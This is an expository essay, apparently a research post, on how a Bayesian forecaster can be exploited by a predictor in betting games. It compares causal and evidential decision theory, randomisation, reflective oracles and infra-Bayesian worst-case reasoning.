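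This doesn't happen to Bob. Ryabko notes that the example needs uncountably many experts, and an agent whose hypotheses are computer programs has only countably many. For such an agent the ln(1/w) bound holds, so Bob's forecasts stay close to those of his best hypothesis even if all his hypotheses are false. Ryabko also says his conclusions are not about Bayesian versus non-Bayesian inference, because other ways of combining the experts would fail on the example too.

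Ryabko advises making the class large enough to include the truth, by allowing whatever one doesn't understand to be an arbitrary sequence, and he suggests a fair coin as a good distribution for that part. He proves that for any class that includes the truth, some Bayesian mixture does almost as well in log loss as any other forecaster, with a shortfall that grows only logarithmically with time. Bob in effect took this advice by including the fair coin in his class, and he still lost every bet. Ryabko's guarantees are for log loss, where 50% is a safe forecast for a question one can't answer, and he leaves other kinds of loss as an open problem. In the two-question game, Bob still bets when his forecast is 50%, and Omega already knows which answer he will pick.

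## Whether a Bayesian can refuse the bets

Bob could keep his money without predicting any of the answers if he learned that he loses money by betting with Omega. A LessWrong user called Dagon raised this on the day Kosoy posted her comment, pointing out that Bayesians can know that someone else has better estimates than they do, and that the offer of a bet is evidence that the other side thinks it has an advantage. On this view, Bob should consider how likely it is that his opponent is using his choices to minimise his payout.

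Bob's suspicion doesn't help if it can change only p, his probability that the answer is yes, because one side of the bet will still look worth at least five cents. Dagon's objection works only if Bob can have opinions about his bets as well as about the answers. In general reinforcement learning he can, because each prediction is based on a history that includes the action he has just taken, so the result of a bet may depend on the bet.

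### Learning that bets lose

Suppose Omega always has a question that Bob would get wrong. Bob's experience then fits the hypothesis that any bet loses $1 and refusing pays nothing. This hypothesis is about as simple as a hypothesis can be, and using it takes almost no computation.

Bob starts with a weight of 1% on the hypothesis that he loses every bet he takes, and 99% on the hypothesis that his bets win or lose like fair coin flips. A bet is worth −$1 on the first hypothesis and five cents on the second, so he should refuse once the first has a weight above 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. Each lost bet doubles the odds of the first hypothesis. After three losses the odds are 8 to 99, a weight of 7.5%, and Bob stops if he considers only the next round. If he has a thousand rounds to play, he should persist for longer, because a single win would refute the first hypothesis and he could then expect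 to make five cents a round for the rest of the game. Even so, he quits after twelve straight losses. If the first hypothesis is true, he has lost $12 instead of the $1,000 he would lose by betting every round.

In the two-question game Bob wins a quarter of his bets, so the hypothesis that fits is that any bet wins with probability 1/4. Starting from the same weights, a Bob who thinks only about the next round stops after roughly twenty bets, having lost about $9. Omega could keep him betting longer by letting him win more often. But a Bob with a hypothesis for every possible win rate will quit once his record falls clearly below 47.6%, his break-even rate, so Omega can't win much from him this way.

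Bob has to refuse both questions. If he refuses A but says yes to B, Omega asks B whenever the answer is no and asks A otherwise. Bob then loses $1 half the time and never wins, which is slightly worse than betting on both.

This kind of hypothesis also avoids the problem that kept Bob from learning Omega's pattern. The rule that the truth is the opposite of what he expects took too much computation, because he had to compute his own forecast before he could use it. To use the rule that the truth is the opposite of what he has just bet, he only has to look up the bet in his record. This rule also doesn't undermine itself, because Bob can believe both of its predictions at once: "no" after a bet on yes and "yes" after a bet on no.

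Kosoy's claim that a Bayesian has no grounds for turning down the bets holds only under the causality assumption, which makes Bob use the same p for both sides. Without that assumption, he can believe that whichever answer he bets on will be false, so both bets look worth −$1 to him. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that Bob must either drop the causality assumption, and so believe in an odd causal structure, or let Omega exploit him.

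Given that choice, the odd causal structure seems worth accepting. Bob has to believe something strange about his bets, but he stops losing money. That belief may have other consequences, though.

### Betting against a flood

The belief is harmless as long as Bob cares only about the bets. But suppose a river floods his house in one spring out of fifty, causing $50,000 of damage, and Omega can ask him whether it will flood this year. Bob has come to believe that the true answer is always the opposite of his bet. If he refuses to bet, he expects to lose 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 to flooding. If he bets that it will flood, he expects to lose $1 and keep his house dry. He therefore bets on the flood to prevent it, and would still do so if Omega raised the stake to $900.

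The bet has no effect on the river. Omega foresees that Bob will bet on a flood, so it asks him about the river only in the 98% of springs when there won't be one. In the remaining springs it asks about something else, and the house floods. Every bet Bob makes on a flood is followed by a dry spring, so his experience confirms his theory perfectly. After a flood, he may even conclude that he should have found someone else to take the bet. At a stake of $900, he pays Omega an average of $882 a year, and his house floods exactly as often as before.

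The correct explanation is that Omega foresaw the bet and chose the question to suit it. Because Bob hears the question before he bets, a hypothesis that explained the choice of question would have to predict his bet, and he has no hypothesis that can. In the version he can compute, the answer depends on the bet after he has placed it. The two explanations match on everything Bob actually does and differ only on what would have happened if he had done something else, which he never sees.

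Bob would presumably give the idea that bets steer rivers a very low probability at first, but this protects him only so much because the stakes are so unequal. If the idea is wrong, betting $1 on a flood costs him about 96 cents on average, and if it is right, the bet saves him $999. He should therefore bet once he gives the idea a probability of about one in a thousand. If he starts at one in a billion and all his other hypotheses treat the answers as coin flips, he reaches that level after twenty lost bets. He needs 26 to start refusing ordinary bets, so he starts betting on floods before the idea does him any good.

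### Signs and causes

A different way to refuse is to treat a bet as a sign of the answer without believing that it has any effect on it. Philosophers distinguish two ways of evaluating an action when some relevant fact is hidden. Write s for the hidden fact, a for the action and u(s, a) for the payoff. Then

- evidential value of a = sum over s of P(s | a) × u(s, a)
- causal value of a = sum over s of P(s) × u(s, a), when a has no effect on s.

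Evidential decision theory uses the first formula, in which choosing a may change the agent's opinion of s. Causal decision theory uses the second. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies both theories to agents that act and observe repeatedly. Its causal version treats an action as an intervention, meaning that the action is set from outside and everything before it stays unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the closed box. The evidential agent takes only that box because doing so is evidence that the million is there, while the causal agent takes both boxes because its choice cannot affect whether the million is there.

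In the two-question game, s is the question Omega chose together with its true answer. An evidential Bob who understands how Omega works reasons that if he bets on either side, he has a 25% chance of being right. Both bets are worth −$0.475 to him, so he refuses. He can do this while accepting that his bet doesn't affect anything Omega has already done. The dilemma therefore has a gap, because the causality assumption is a claim about the world, and it forces Bob to use the same p for both sides only if he also follows causal decision theory.

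Evidential Bob still bets on the flood. Suppose that Omega asks about the river anyway if it foresees a refusal. Then being asked and betting on a flood is a sure sign of a dry spring, while being asked and refusing leaves the chance of a flood at 2%. Bob knows that the bet doesn't prevent a flood, but he accepts losing money on it because making it is evidence that there won't be one.

A similar problem in decision theory is called XOR blackmail. An honest blackmailer, who is also an excellent predictor, sends a demand for money only if either the recipient's house has termites or the recipient will pay, but not both. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays because paying is evidence that there are no termites, even though it has no effect on them. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, Kosoy formalises the problem and finds that the only optimal policy for an evidential agent who can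 commit in advance is to commit to rejecting the demand. Similarly, if Bob could settle his policy in advance, he would resolve never to bet on the river, because his policy affects only how much he pays Omega.

### The offer of two boxes

The two theories also disagree about Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, who offers two boxes for $1 each and puts $3 in each box that she predicts the buyer won't take. A causal buyer always buys. An evidential buyer treats buying a box as a sign that it is probably empty, so he expects to lose $0.25 on either one and doesn't buy.

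Gelb's bet is the same kind of offer. Bob puts down $1 and gets back $2.10 if he is right, so each side of the bet is like a $1 box that may contain $2.10. Unlike Bob, the causal buyer knows the rules and how accurate the seller is. The buyer loses money without any false belief about how complicated the world is, which suggests that Kosoy's diagnosis is incomplete. But he doesn't know what the seller predicted. If he could work that out, he would buy the other box, so a seller who predicts well must reason in a way he can't fully reproduce.

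Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller can profit even if she predicts the buyer only slightly better than chance. This weakens one possible defence of causal decision theory, that nobody can predict a buyer well enough for the bets to matter. A seller who is right with probability 1/2 + ε makes a profit by putting anything between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes instead of $3. If she is right 55% of the time, for example, she could use $2.10. The buyer would expect to gain at least five cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average. People are at least this predictable when they play rock-paper-scissors. One online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, anyone with its source code can predict it perfectly. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to conclude that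 such a program cannot really be following causal decision theory.

One could also object that the case is irrelevant because the theory was not meant for it. There is little to say to someone who believes this, but the paper points out that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show causal decision theory at its best. A theory that excludes predictable agents would also leave open what such agents, including computer programs, should do.

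A more interesting defence of the buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to escape Tuesday's sale is that causal decision theorists already accept that their advice can change over time. In Newcomb's problem, they would pay to commit to one box before the predictor examines them, but take both boxes afterwards. They can justify this because they can no longer influence the contents after the examination. Evidential agents have a similar problem if both boxes are transparent, since they would pay beforehand to commit to one box but take both once they can see the money. In the sale of the boxes, however, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that could justify a change of mind. The buyer's view changes only because he treats his present choice differently from his future choices.

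One proposed modification to the theory is to accept only *ratifiable* choices, which are those that still look best once the agent knows it will make them. This doesn't help the buyer, because none of his options is ratifiable unless he has a coin whose outcome the seller can't foresee. If he knows he will buy box 1, he would prefer box 2, and vice versa. If he knows he will decline, he should expect to find $3 in both boxes, so he would prefer to buy one.

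Another proposal is to follow on Tuesday whatever plan one would have committed to on Monday. This saves the buyer his $0.20, because planning to buy nothing is better than paying to opt out. But it makes no difference if the sale is the only decision, and it has strange effects in other problems. Suppose that an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the relevant plan is the one the agent would have committed to before its first decision, it should take one box. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision comes after the examination, and it should take both boxes. It is hard to believe that the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the agent first had to decide about a peppermint.

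Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the offer is "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory, and that one has to change the theory substantially or give it up. The offer does seem damaging. *Newcomb University*, a comic dialogue, makes a similar point about a campus where only the experts on avoiding electric shocks get shocked, because they put their fingers in the outlets and children, animals and freshmen don't. But the obvious replacement is evidential decision theory, and the flood shows that an evidential Bob has problems too.

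### When Bob has to play

All these ways of refusing depend on Bob being free to refuse. In another game, he has to press one of two buttons every round. Omega predicts which button he will press and puts $1 behind the other one. Bob follows a deterministic policy, so he presses an empty button every time.

If Bob uses causal decision theory and knows the rules, he is sure that exactly one button pays. His probabilities for the two buttons sum to 1, so he always expects at least 50 cents from one of them, but he always gets nothing. Omega could charge him 40 cents a round, and he would agree to play because he would expect to gain at least 10 cents.

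Bob forecasts much better if he learns from the results of his actions. The hypothesis that both buttons pay nothing fits everything he sees. If he starts with 1% on this hypothesis and 99% on the hypothesis that the dollar is behind a random button, he has more than 90% on the first after ten rounds. From then on he correctly expects to win almost nothing. He would now refuse to pay 40 cents to play, which is an improvement, but he still never wins a dollar if he has to play.

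This time Bob's forecasts are right in every round, so he has no reason to look for a better hypothesis, as he would if he lost twenty bets in a row while expecting to win half of them. Yet he could earn 50 cents a round on average by choosing his button with a coin toss that Omega can't foresee. He would find the dollar about half the time and earn about $500 over a thousand rounds.

On his own hypothesis both buttons are worthless, so tossing a coin to choose between them is pointless. It wouldn't help if Omega showed him the dollar behind the other button after each round. He would learn that the money is always behind the button he didn't press, but a hypothesis on which pressing a button empties it would fit that just as well. To see any value in the coin, he would need a hypothesis on which a button chosen by the coin can pay when a button he picks himself does not. He has never tossed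 the coin, so he has no evidence for or against that hypothesis.

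## What randomising repairs and what it leaves open

A coin toss helps in the two-question game too. Suppose Bob waits for Omega's question and then tosses a fair coin to choose between yes and no. Omega can foresee everything about him except how the coin will land. Whatever the true answer is, the coin picks it half the time, so Bob expects to make

0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 per round,

compared with a loss of 47.5 cents for any fixed pair of answers. Over a thousand rounds he makes $50 on average, with a standard deviation of about $33, and he has a 93% chance of finishing ahead. Omega gains nothing from having more questions to choose from, because the coin is right half the time on all of them.

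Bob's five cents come from the bonus that Gelb added to even odds, not from outwitting Omega. Without the bonus he would only break even, because the coin just puts Omega back in the position of a bookie who picks questions at random.

The coin doesn't have to be exactly fair. If the coin says yes with a probability q above 1/2, Omega looks for a question whose answer is no, and finds one three times out of four. Bob is then right with probability 0.75(1 − q) + 0.25q, so he wins an average of 0.575 − 1.05q dollars a round, which is positive as long as q is below about 55%.

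### Why the coin has to be hidden

If Omega can foresee how the coin will land, it knows what Bob will say to each question before it chooses one. Bob then loses 47.5 cents a round again, as if his answers were fixed. Foreseeing about one toss in ten is enough to eliminate his profit.

A *pseudorandom generator* is no better if Omega can predict it. Such a generator is a program that stretches a short starting number, the seed, into a long string of digits that look random. Anyone who has the program and the seed can produce the same string, and Omega may be able to work out the seed from Bob's answers. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and each answer rules out roughly half of those that remain, so after 35 or 40 rounds Omega will almost certainly know which one Bob is using. Cryptographic generators have much longer seeds, but they are secure only against opponents with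 limited computing power, and Omega has more of it than Bob does.

The philosopher Thomas Icard (2019) points out in *Why Be Random?* that how random a device has to be depends on its purpose. For some tasks, it is enough to check whether a clock's second hand is on an odd or even number. Someone assigning patients to treatments needs a device unrelated to the patients' traits, and it doesn't matter who else can predict it. Bob needs a device that his opponent can't predict.

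Randomising also solves the problem of weather that always goes against the forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can, with high probability, get arbitrarily close to calibration in the long run, whatever the weather. The weather may even depend on the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not on the result of today's random draw. If the forecaster picks between 49% and 51% at random, for example, the weather can't be on the wrong side of the forecast every time. Foster and Vohra built the randomness into the forecasting method rather than deriving it from a prior.

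### Why expected utility does not ask for a coin

The coin looks best to Bob when he believes the answer to Omega's question is equally likely to be yes or no. This belief is the *least favourable prior* for the game, because it leaves him with the least to gain. At 50%, betting yes, betting no and tossing the coin are each worth exactly five cents, and at any other probability one of the two bets is worth more.

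So even this belief gives Bob no reason to toss the coin, because he calculates that always saying yes is just as good. Against Omega, though, always saying yes loses 47.5 cents a round, while tossing the coin makes 5 cents. If he breaks the tie with a rule such as "when in doubt, say yes", he follows Bayesian principles perfectly, but Omega can exploit him as before.

Kosoy put this point in terms of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If we treat the bets as a game between Bob and Omega, Bob's equilibrium strategy is to flip a fair coin, and Omega's is to ask questions whose answers are evenly split. Always saying yes is also a best reply for Bob to Omega's strategy, but it is not part of an equilibrium, because Omega would respond by asking questions whose answer is no. Kosoy concluded that requiring Bayes-optimality (the highest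 expected utility under the prior) doesn't constrain the policy enough.

The same problem arises in statistics. In *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) consider a player who must predict whether an outcome will be 0 or 1 and loses a point if wrong. If both outcomes are equally likely, every way of choosing is optimal, but only tossing a fair coin minimises the worst-case expected loss. They remark that knowing the least favourable distribution is "of no help whatsoever" in finding this strategy.

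The Brier score, by contrast, penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome. Under the same even distribution, the only optimal forecast is 50%, which also has the best worst case. A forecaster can hedge by saying 50%, so it doesn't need a coin. Bob can't do this because he has to name one of the two answers.

Tossing a fair coin whenever two options tie works for Bob in Gelb's game because the payoffs are symmetric, but it fails in general. Suppose a correct "yes" pays $3, a correct "no" pays $1 and a wrong answer pays nothing. Omega knows Bob's policy but can't see the coin, and it can always find a question with whichever true answer it chooses. If Bob thinks "yes" has probability 1/4, both answers are worth 75 cents to him.

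| Bob's policy | Average if the answer is yes | Average if the answer is no | What he can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| always say yes | $3.00 | $0 | $0 |
| always say no | $0 | $1.00 | $0 |
| toss a fair coin | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| say yes with probability 1/4 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |

If Bob randomises with a fair coin, Omega asks only questions whose answer is no. To do as well as he can, Bob has to choose the odds that make Omega indifferent between the two kinds of question. His expected utility calculation gives him no reason to prefer those odds, because it values every mixture at 75 cents.

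He also can't always copy the coin's odds from his own beliefs. In this example, the belief at which his options tie and the best coin's probability of saying yes are both 1/4, but only because the two mistakes pay the same. If wrongly saying yes cost him $1, his options would tie at a belief of 2/5, while the best coin would say yes with probability 1/5 and guarantee him 60 cents on average.

### A little hidden noise

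The game theorist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 how players who never randomise can appear to do so. In his model, each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, in a way that only that player can see. Each time, one option is strictly best, and the player takes it. The choice looks random to everyone else, and as the variations get smaller, the probability of each option approaches its probability in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. This result is called *purification*.

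Bob could similarly add a hidden random amount between −1 and +1 percentage points to his probability of yes before each bet, then bet on whichever answer looks more likely. He would say yes half the time at 50%, three quarters of the time at 50.5%, and always from 51% upwards. The noise therefore protects him only near 50%, but his forecasts settle towards 50% anyway if Omega keeps asking questions whose true answer he considers less likely.

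The log-loss bound limits what he loses before then. With a prior weight of 1% on fair coin flips, Bob can lean towards false answers by at most 230 percentage points in total. Each point costs him at most $1.05, so after T rounds he should have made at least 0.05T − 242 dollars on average, which is $258 after 10,000 rounds. Without the noise, an Omega that always has a question he would get wrong takes $10,000 from him over the same rounds.

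Adding noise can even lead Bob to the right odds in the 3-to-1 game. Suppose he estimates the probability of "yes" from how often it has been right so far, then adds noise of up to two percentage points either way. At an estimate of 25%, he says yes half the time, which is too often, so Omega asks questions whose answer is no, and his estimate falls. When it reaches 24%, he says yes a quarter of the time, and Omega no longer gains by favouring either kind of question.

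Bob, though, would consider the noise a small mistake. When he gives one answer a probability of 50.5%, the noise makes him choose the other a quarter of the time, which he expects to cost him about half a cent a round. He would switch it off if he could. Harsanyi's players have no reason to do the same, because their payoffs actually vary and they always take the better option. Bob's payoffs are fixed, so his designer would have to add the noise for reasons that Bob does not share.

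The noise also has to be new each time. Foster and H. Peyton Young studied a single small change to the payoffs, drawn at random from a continuous range. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains its effect on *matching pennies*, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. Rational players randomise only when both sides have exactly the same value to them, which almost never happens after such a change. So they don't randomise, and they fail either to learn to predict each other or to act on their predictions.

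### Reflective oracles

Kosoy expected some readers to reply that a Bayesian only needs a justification for randomising, and she mentioned that reflective oracles might provide one. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced them to let agents reason about a world that contains other agents like themselves.

Two computer programs play matching pennies, and each has the other's source code. If each program runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. They can't both predict correctly, because whichever one was going to lose would switch sides. Even an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer by itself, wouldn't help if it told them only whether any ordinary program will eventually halt. A program that uses this oracle can't, in general, predict another program that uses it.

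A reflective oracle answers whether a given program, which can itself call the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. If the program always halts with a 0 or a 1, the oracle answers yes when the probability is greater than p and no when it is smaller. When the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

This exception avoids the diagonal argument. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

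An agent with two actions uses the oracle as follows. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected payoffs of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a short program that outputs 1 with probability

1/2 + (u₁ − u₀)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. It takes action 1 if the oracle says yes and action 0 if it says no. The agent always takes the better action if there is one, and at a tie the oracle decides. It doesn't have to simulate its opponent, because the oracle handles everything that the program refers to.

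Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several such agents meet, the odds with which they act form a Nash equilibrium. This result supplies what the fair-coin rule lacked. If Bob and Omega both used a reflective oracle in the 3-to-1 game, the only consistent oracle would make Bob say yes a quarter of the time. When a question is repeated, the oracle draws its answer independently each time, so Omega could ask exactly what Bob asks and learn his odds, but not the answer he is about to get.

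These agents know which game they are in and how the others choose. Wyeth and colleagues extend the idea to Bayesians who must learn how their opponents play. Their players consider every strategy that a program with access to the oracle could carry out. Bob's mixture of hypotheses took more computation than any hypothesis in it, but this class of strategies contains a suitable mixture and the best replies to it. In a repeated game, the players eventually come close to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care mainly about the current round, they end up choosing heads about half the time.

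Bayesians randomise here even though some deterministic policy is always among their best, because, as Wyeth and colleagues explain, such a policy may not be in the class. Suppose that in round t a player asks the oracle what the t-th program on a list of all programs is likely to do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one differs from this player's behaviour in at least one round. The oracle can also create the exact ties that Foster and Young's argument rules out. Some programs never halt, and the oracle fills in the probabilities they leave unassigned. The values it fills in affect the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

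Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies the same device to pure forecasting. One example, similar to one in Kosoy's 2017 paper, is a stream in which every second bit copies the one before. To show that a Bayesian mixture learns the pattern, Kusum constructs a rival hypothesis that follows the copying rule where it applies and repeats the mixture's own forecasts everywhere else. Bob couldn't hold such a hypothesis because it refers to his own forecasts. With a reflective oracle, the hypothesis is in the class, so the mixture's log loss exceeds the rival's by at most a fixed amount. The mixture and the rival differ only on the copied bits, so the mixture must learn to predict those. Kusum also derives a form of calibration that holds on every sequence.

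Nobody can build a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist by a fixed-point theorem, which doesn't tell us how to construct one. Wyeth and colleagues, building on a result from 2016, show that some are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities but can't determine how close any guess is. An agent that has to bet today must stop at some guess and toss a real coin with those odds, so the oracle doesn't help if Omega can foresee the toss.

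A more serious problem for Bob is that Omega must belong to the same class. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the laws of physics can be computed with the agent's own oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe the assumption that all players share an oracle as critical. They find it hard to justify, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent that only needs to predict itself can also sensibly use one oracle for everything. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles, and a variant called the reflective universal inductor, for agents that predict their own future actions.

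Bob cannot model Kosoy's Omega, and even with an oracle there are still predictors he cannot model. Against such a predictor, nothing guarantees that his forecast will be exactly 50%. If it is 50.0001%, with the oracle he will say yes every time, and Omega can exploit that. In this respect the hidden noise is the better repair, because it also works when the forecast is only close to 50%.

### When a Bayesian has a reason to randomise

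Icard asks whether an agent could ever do strictly better by tossing a coin, given the standard proof that it can't. He assumes that an action has the same payoff whether the agent chooses it directly or by tossing a coin. Without this assumption, a Bayesian may well prefer to toss one. Suppose Bob believes that Omega knows his odds and picks its questions accordingly. Tossing a fair coin is then worth $0.05 to him and a fixed answer is worth −$0.475, so the coin is better than any deterministic policy that bets.

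Bob could perhaps learn this from experience if his designer made "let the coin decide" a separate action that appears in his record. He might find that the answers he picks himself keep losing while those picked by the coin win half the time. This hypothesis, like the one that every bet loses, is simple enough for him to hold. In the game where he has to press a button, he would lose nothing by trying the coin, because he already expects both buttons to be empty.

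This repair is fairly easy to make, and I see no Bayesian principle against it. It leaves two problems. The designer has to offer coins with suitable odds, and Bob may still believe that any answer he picks himself will turn out false. If so, he will still bet on floods because he thinks the bet will keep his house dry.

Icard keeps the assumption and finds two other reasons to randomise. One is limited memory. Making all the random choices in advance can't replace randomising at each step if the agent has nowhere to store the resulting plan. Icard's example is an agent that watches a coin which lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with each equally likely at first. The agent has to guess which, and it can remember only its current guess.

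The best deterministic method is to guess 99% until the first tail, then guess 90% forever. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but after 500 it is hardly better than chance, because by then a tail has almost certainly appeared in either case. A randomising agent also switches to 90% after a tail, but after each later head it has about a 3% chance of switching back. It is right at least 77% of the time after any number of tosses beyond a few dozen.

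The same thing happens to a forgetful driver who will pass 35 stop signs. Each sign has a 10% chance of a patrol officer, who will fine him 20 if he doesn't stop, and stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, at an expected cost of 27.1, but he can't follow it because he can't remember how many he has skipped. Always stopping costs 28.1 and never stopping costs 70. Randomising does better than either, since skipping each sign with probability 10% has an expected cost of 27.4.

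These examples are counterexamples to the physicist E. T. Jaynes's claim that for every randomised method there is a better non-random one that takes more thought, because the driver cannot gain a memory by thinking harder. But they have little to do with Omega, since the driver's coin works just as well if the patrol officers' schedule is fixed and everyone can see how the coin lands. Bob would still lose the two-question game even if he had perfect memory.

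Icard's other reason is closer to Bob's situation. An agent may have to act before it has worked out a sensible prior, and the best option it has found by then may involve randomising. A footballer taking a penalty has no time to devise a plan that would reliably beat the goalkeeper more than half the time, but choosing a side at random guarantees an even chance that the keeper will guess wrong. Icard thinks this explains most of the intuitive appeal of randomising against a clever opponent. This reason is compatible with Bayesianism because it applies only to agents who have not yet formed a prior.

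Unlike the footballer, Bob has a prior and has had all the time he needs to use it. But his prior leaves out Omega, and more thought will not change that. He could act like the footballer and set his prior aside when he meets an opponent like this, but he would then need another way to rank his options. The footballer prefers the random kick because of what it guarantees, and expected utility under a single prior does not take guarantees into account.

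## Choosing by the worst case over a set of distributions

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian agent in Gelb's example, ranks her options by what they guarantee. Her hypothesis is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions, and she doesn't try to say how likely each distribution in it is. She values a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set, and follows the policy for which this value is highest. In symbols, she looks for the policy π that achieves

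max over π of [ min over P in C of U_P(π) ],

where C is her set and U_P(π) is what π earns on average if P is the true distribution. Decision theorists call this rule *maximin*. In a second interview with Filan, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy compared it to imagining an adversary who selects a distribution out of the set.

For a single yes-no question, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. Suppose Ingrid thinks the probability p of "yes" is between 0.3 and 0.45. At Gelb's odds, saying yes is worth 2.1p − 1, which could be as low as −$0.37. Saying no is worth 1.1 − 2.1p, which is at least $0.155, so she says no. If her interval ran from 0.4 to 0.6 instead, either answer could be worth as little as −$0.16, so she would refuse to bet. Bob can never refuse these odds because he judges both answers by the same p, whereas Ingrid judges "yes" by the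 lowest p in her interval and "no" by the highest.

*Convex* means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages doesn't change any policy's worst case, because an average of two expected payoffs can't be lower than both. *Closed* means that the set includes its boundary, so there is always a worst case.

### A set as a property of the world

On AXRP, Kosoy suggested to Filan that we can think of a credal set as a property the world might have. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives this hypothesis probability 1. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, including coin flips, the digits of pi, or an encoding of the answer to a problem that no computer can solve.

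Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over the whole set. Kosoy replied that any such average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits too. The agent must be able to compute those predictions, which brings back the assumption that the odd bits are simple.

Suppose Bob and Ingrid both know about the even bits, and somebody offers them Gelb's bet on each of the first thousand bits. They each win $550 on the even ones. If every odd bit has the value Bob considers less likely, he loses $500 on those and ends up with $50. Ingrid's hypothesis allows any odd bit to be the opposite of her answer, so she doesn't bet on them and keeps her $550.

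Ingrid can describe her set in one sentence, although most of its members are far too complex for her to compute. She doesn't need to compute them, because she can find a policy's worst case from the constraint alone. For example, she knows that a bet on an odd bit could lose however she places it. She avoids Bob's false certainty because her hypothesis is true as long as the set contains the actual distribution, which is possible even if the world takes more computation than she has.

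She can still be wrong, of course. If an even bit turns out to be one, her hypothesis is as false as any of Bob's. But limited computing power no longer forces her to be wrong, since she could always fall back on the set of all distributions, which is true of every world and tells her almost nothing. (In practice she starts with a prior over many sets and has to learn which of them hold.)

### Ingrid plays the two-question game

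Ingrid agrees with Bob about the two questions, so she gives each of the four combinations of answers a probability of 25%. She has no opinion on how Omega chooses its question. For each combination, the probability that Omega asks A can be anything from 0 to 1, so each distribution in her set is specified by four numbers. Her set includes any prior Bob might hold about the game.

| Policy | Worst case | Best case |
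|---|---|---|
| bet on both questions | −$0.475 | $0.575 |
| bet on one, refuse the other | −$0.50 | $0.55 |
| refuse both | $0 | $0 |
| bet on both with a hidden fair coin | $0.05 | $0.05 |

The worst cases for the first two policies are the losses Omega inflicts on Bob. In the best cases, Omega instead looks for a question she would get right.

If Omega can foresee her coin, her set of distributions has to allow Omega's choice of question to depend on the toss. Each result of the toss fixes her answers, and those answers have their own worst case. Using the visible coin gives her only the average of these worst cases, so it can't beat refusing. If the coin is hidden, the question has to be independent of the toss in every distribution in the set. She then makes five cents a round on average, as Bob would with the same coin.

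*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* concludes that betting always has a negative worst-case value, so Ingrid systematically refuses. This is correct if her answers are fixed or her coin is visible, but if the coin is hidden, she should bet under the same rule.

Ingrid can keep the causality assumption, since no member of her set lets her bet influence the answer or the question. But the worst member depends on which policy she is considering. If she considers saying yes to everything, the worst member is an Omega that looks for questions whose answer is no, and if she considers saying no, it is one that looks for questions whose answer is yes. She can therefore expect to lose with either answer, which Bob couldn't express with a single p.

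This also stops her from paying Omega to keep the river down. Suppose her set fixes the chance of a flood at 2% whatever she bets. Refusing then costs her $1,000 a year in expected damage under every distribution in the set. She refuses because betting $1 on a flood would cost her the same $1,000 plus, in the worst case, where Omega asks only in dry springs, another 98 cents.

### The minimax theorem and the saddle point

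An imaginary adversary could choose a distribution after seeing Ingrid's policy, or it could choose first and let her respond. She can't do worse by moving second, so

max over π of [ min over P of U_P(π) ] ≤ min over P of [ max over π of U_P(π) ].

The left side is the most she can guarantee. The right side is what a Bayesian who knew the distribution would earn under the least favourable one. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides are equal in finite games of this kind if the players may randomise. Grünwald and Dawid give a version for credal sets. It covers any closed convex set of distributions over finitely many outcomes, as long as the payoffs are bounded and the adversary's choice does not depend on the action the player actually draws.

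If the number of actions is finite, a *saddle point* also exists. It consists of a distribution P* and a policy π* such that π* is a best reply to P* and no distribution in the set is worse for π* than P*. In the two-question game, P* can be an Omega that picks its question at random or one that always asks A. No policy can earn more than five cents a round against P*, and the fair coin earns five cents against every member of the set, so both sides of the formula equal $0.05.

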